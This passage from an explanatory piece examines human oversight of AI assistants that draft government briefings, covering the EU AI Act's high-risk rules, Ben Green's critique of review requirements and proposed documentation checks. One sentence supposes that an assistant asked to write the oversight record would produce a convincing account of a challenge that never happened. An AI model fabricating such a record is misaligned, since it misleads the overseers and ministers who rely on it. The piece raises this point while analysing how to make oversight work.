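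The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and ignore or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not help much, since warnings failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, in most cases, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

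### Do briefing tools count as high-risk?

A tool that only helps officials brief ministers would probably not count as high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, border control, public benefits and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive, and general policy advice is not on it. A tool that assessed whether someone qualified for housing benefit would probably count as high-risk.

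It is less clear whether general-purpose assistants count as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a product does if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. An assistant such as Copilot could therefore count as high-risk because officials could use it to assess benefit claims, even if a ministry uses it only for briefings. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

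Suppliers also can't avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring a person to check the output, because the classification depends on the tool's task. In the European Commission's examples for courts, a tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment from the case file is high-risk, even though a judge will review it. A tool that improves the style of a judge's own text is exempt, as is one that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed, provided it does not suggest the answers. A specific recommendation on a case is too influential to count as "preparatory" work.

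A department could use the same distinction for briefings, although the Act doesn't require it to. The official would write the bus submission first, and the assistant would then compare it with the evaluation and list any findings the official had left out. This would save much less time than starting from an AI draft, but the official would form a view before the tool could influence it.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Public authorities' older high-risk systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the European Commission.

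### Green's objection to human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He argued that the policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the research suggested most people could not do reliably.

Green thought this could make matters worse than having no rule. A government can defend a faulty tool by promising that a person will check it, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that case before the agency adopts the tool.

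The caseworker experiment supports Green's premise, because the caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Green wrote mainly about algorithms that score or classify people, but a briefing may be harder to oversee than a score, because it can leave out an option or contain an unstated value judgment.

The best reply is that people can oversee a tool when they have the right information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff at an American child welfare hotline who saw an algorithm's risk score for each family. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had also heard the caller's account, which could give them a reason to doubt a score.

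This result shows that review sometimes works, but not that it would work for an official who has only the AI draft and 20 minutes. A government also can't respond to Green by removing the person from the process, because somebody has to answer for advice to a minister. The dispute is therefore mostly about what having a review rule proves. Such a rule can establish who is responsible, but a department shouldn't count it as protection against errors until it has tested whether its reviewers find them.

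### Showing how officials challenged a draft

AlgorithmWatch criticises review rules because an official can satisfy them by skimming a document and approving it. The guidelines by Helming and Marsh require officials to treat every chatbot output as a first draft that reflects choices they did not make, and to show how they "challenged or accepted the chatbot's choices."

A team first decides whether the tool could affect the framing, options, trade-offs or recommendation. If so, it names one person who is responsible for how the chatbot is used, and another who checks. The responsible person tries different prompts, consults experts or other sources, and keeps a short record that answers three questions:

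- What did the chatbot contribute?
- What did the team accept, and what did it treat with scepticism?
- Did the team consider other framings or options where they mattered?

The checker sends the work back if the record does not show a real challenge. Occasionally, the team compares a sample of its papers with the records to look for repeated problems, such as a group the chatbot keeps leaving out. In the fictional example, the team finds that retailers and disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. This review could catch homogenisation, which nobody can see in a single paper.

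The guidelines are a recommendation, and nobody appears to have tested them. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or "just create[s] paperwork", and answers that it depends on whether people use the records.

The farming study suggests a more serious problem. Its analysts seldom mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, so a record written from memory would probably have been sincere but wrong. An official in a hurry could also ask the assistant to write the record, and it would produce a convincing account of a challenge that never happened. Saved prompts and the list Alex sent to the manager beforehand are better evidence because they don't depend on memory. A department could test whether the records help by giving two groups the same flawed AI draft and asking only one group to keep records.

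### Deadlines and staffing

Officials are most likely to skip these steps when they are busy. Spatola argues that relying on a tool can be a rational response to productivity targets and lack of time, because questioning it takes effort and may bring the official no reward. He also found that tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. If that also happens in government, a check that works in the first month may work less well after a year of good drafts.

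Helming and Marsh want managers to include time for checks in their plans, even under pressure. Suppose the assistant saves two hours on the bus submission. The extra prompts and the record take the drafter 50 minutes, and the check takes the manager 20, so the department still saves 50 minutes. But if it has already cut posts assuming that each submission saves two hours, nobody will have the 70 minutes for the safeguards.

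Senior readers have even less time. A special adviser who receives 30 to 50 submissions a day would need five to eight hours to spend ten minutes on each record, so someone earlier in the clearance chain has to do most of the checking. A department may also have to limit the full procedure to expensive or irreversible decisions and a random sample of the rest.

Some teams also lack anyone who could do the check well. An independent estimate of the bus subsidy's cost requires someone who knows how to make one, and a small team may have only the official who wrote the draft. Helming and Marsh advise such teams to send the work to a specialist or, if they can't, to make clear how they verified the claims behind the recommendation. A team that finishes its draft at half past three for a four o'clock deadline won't have time for either, but it can still tell the minister which figures nobody has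 checked.
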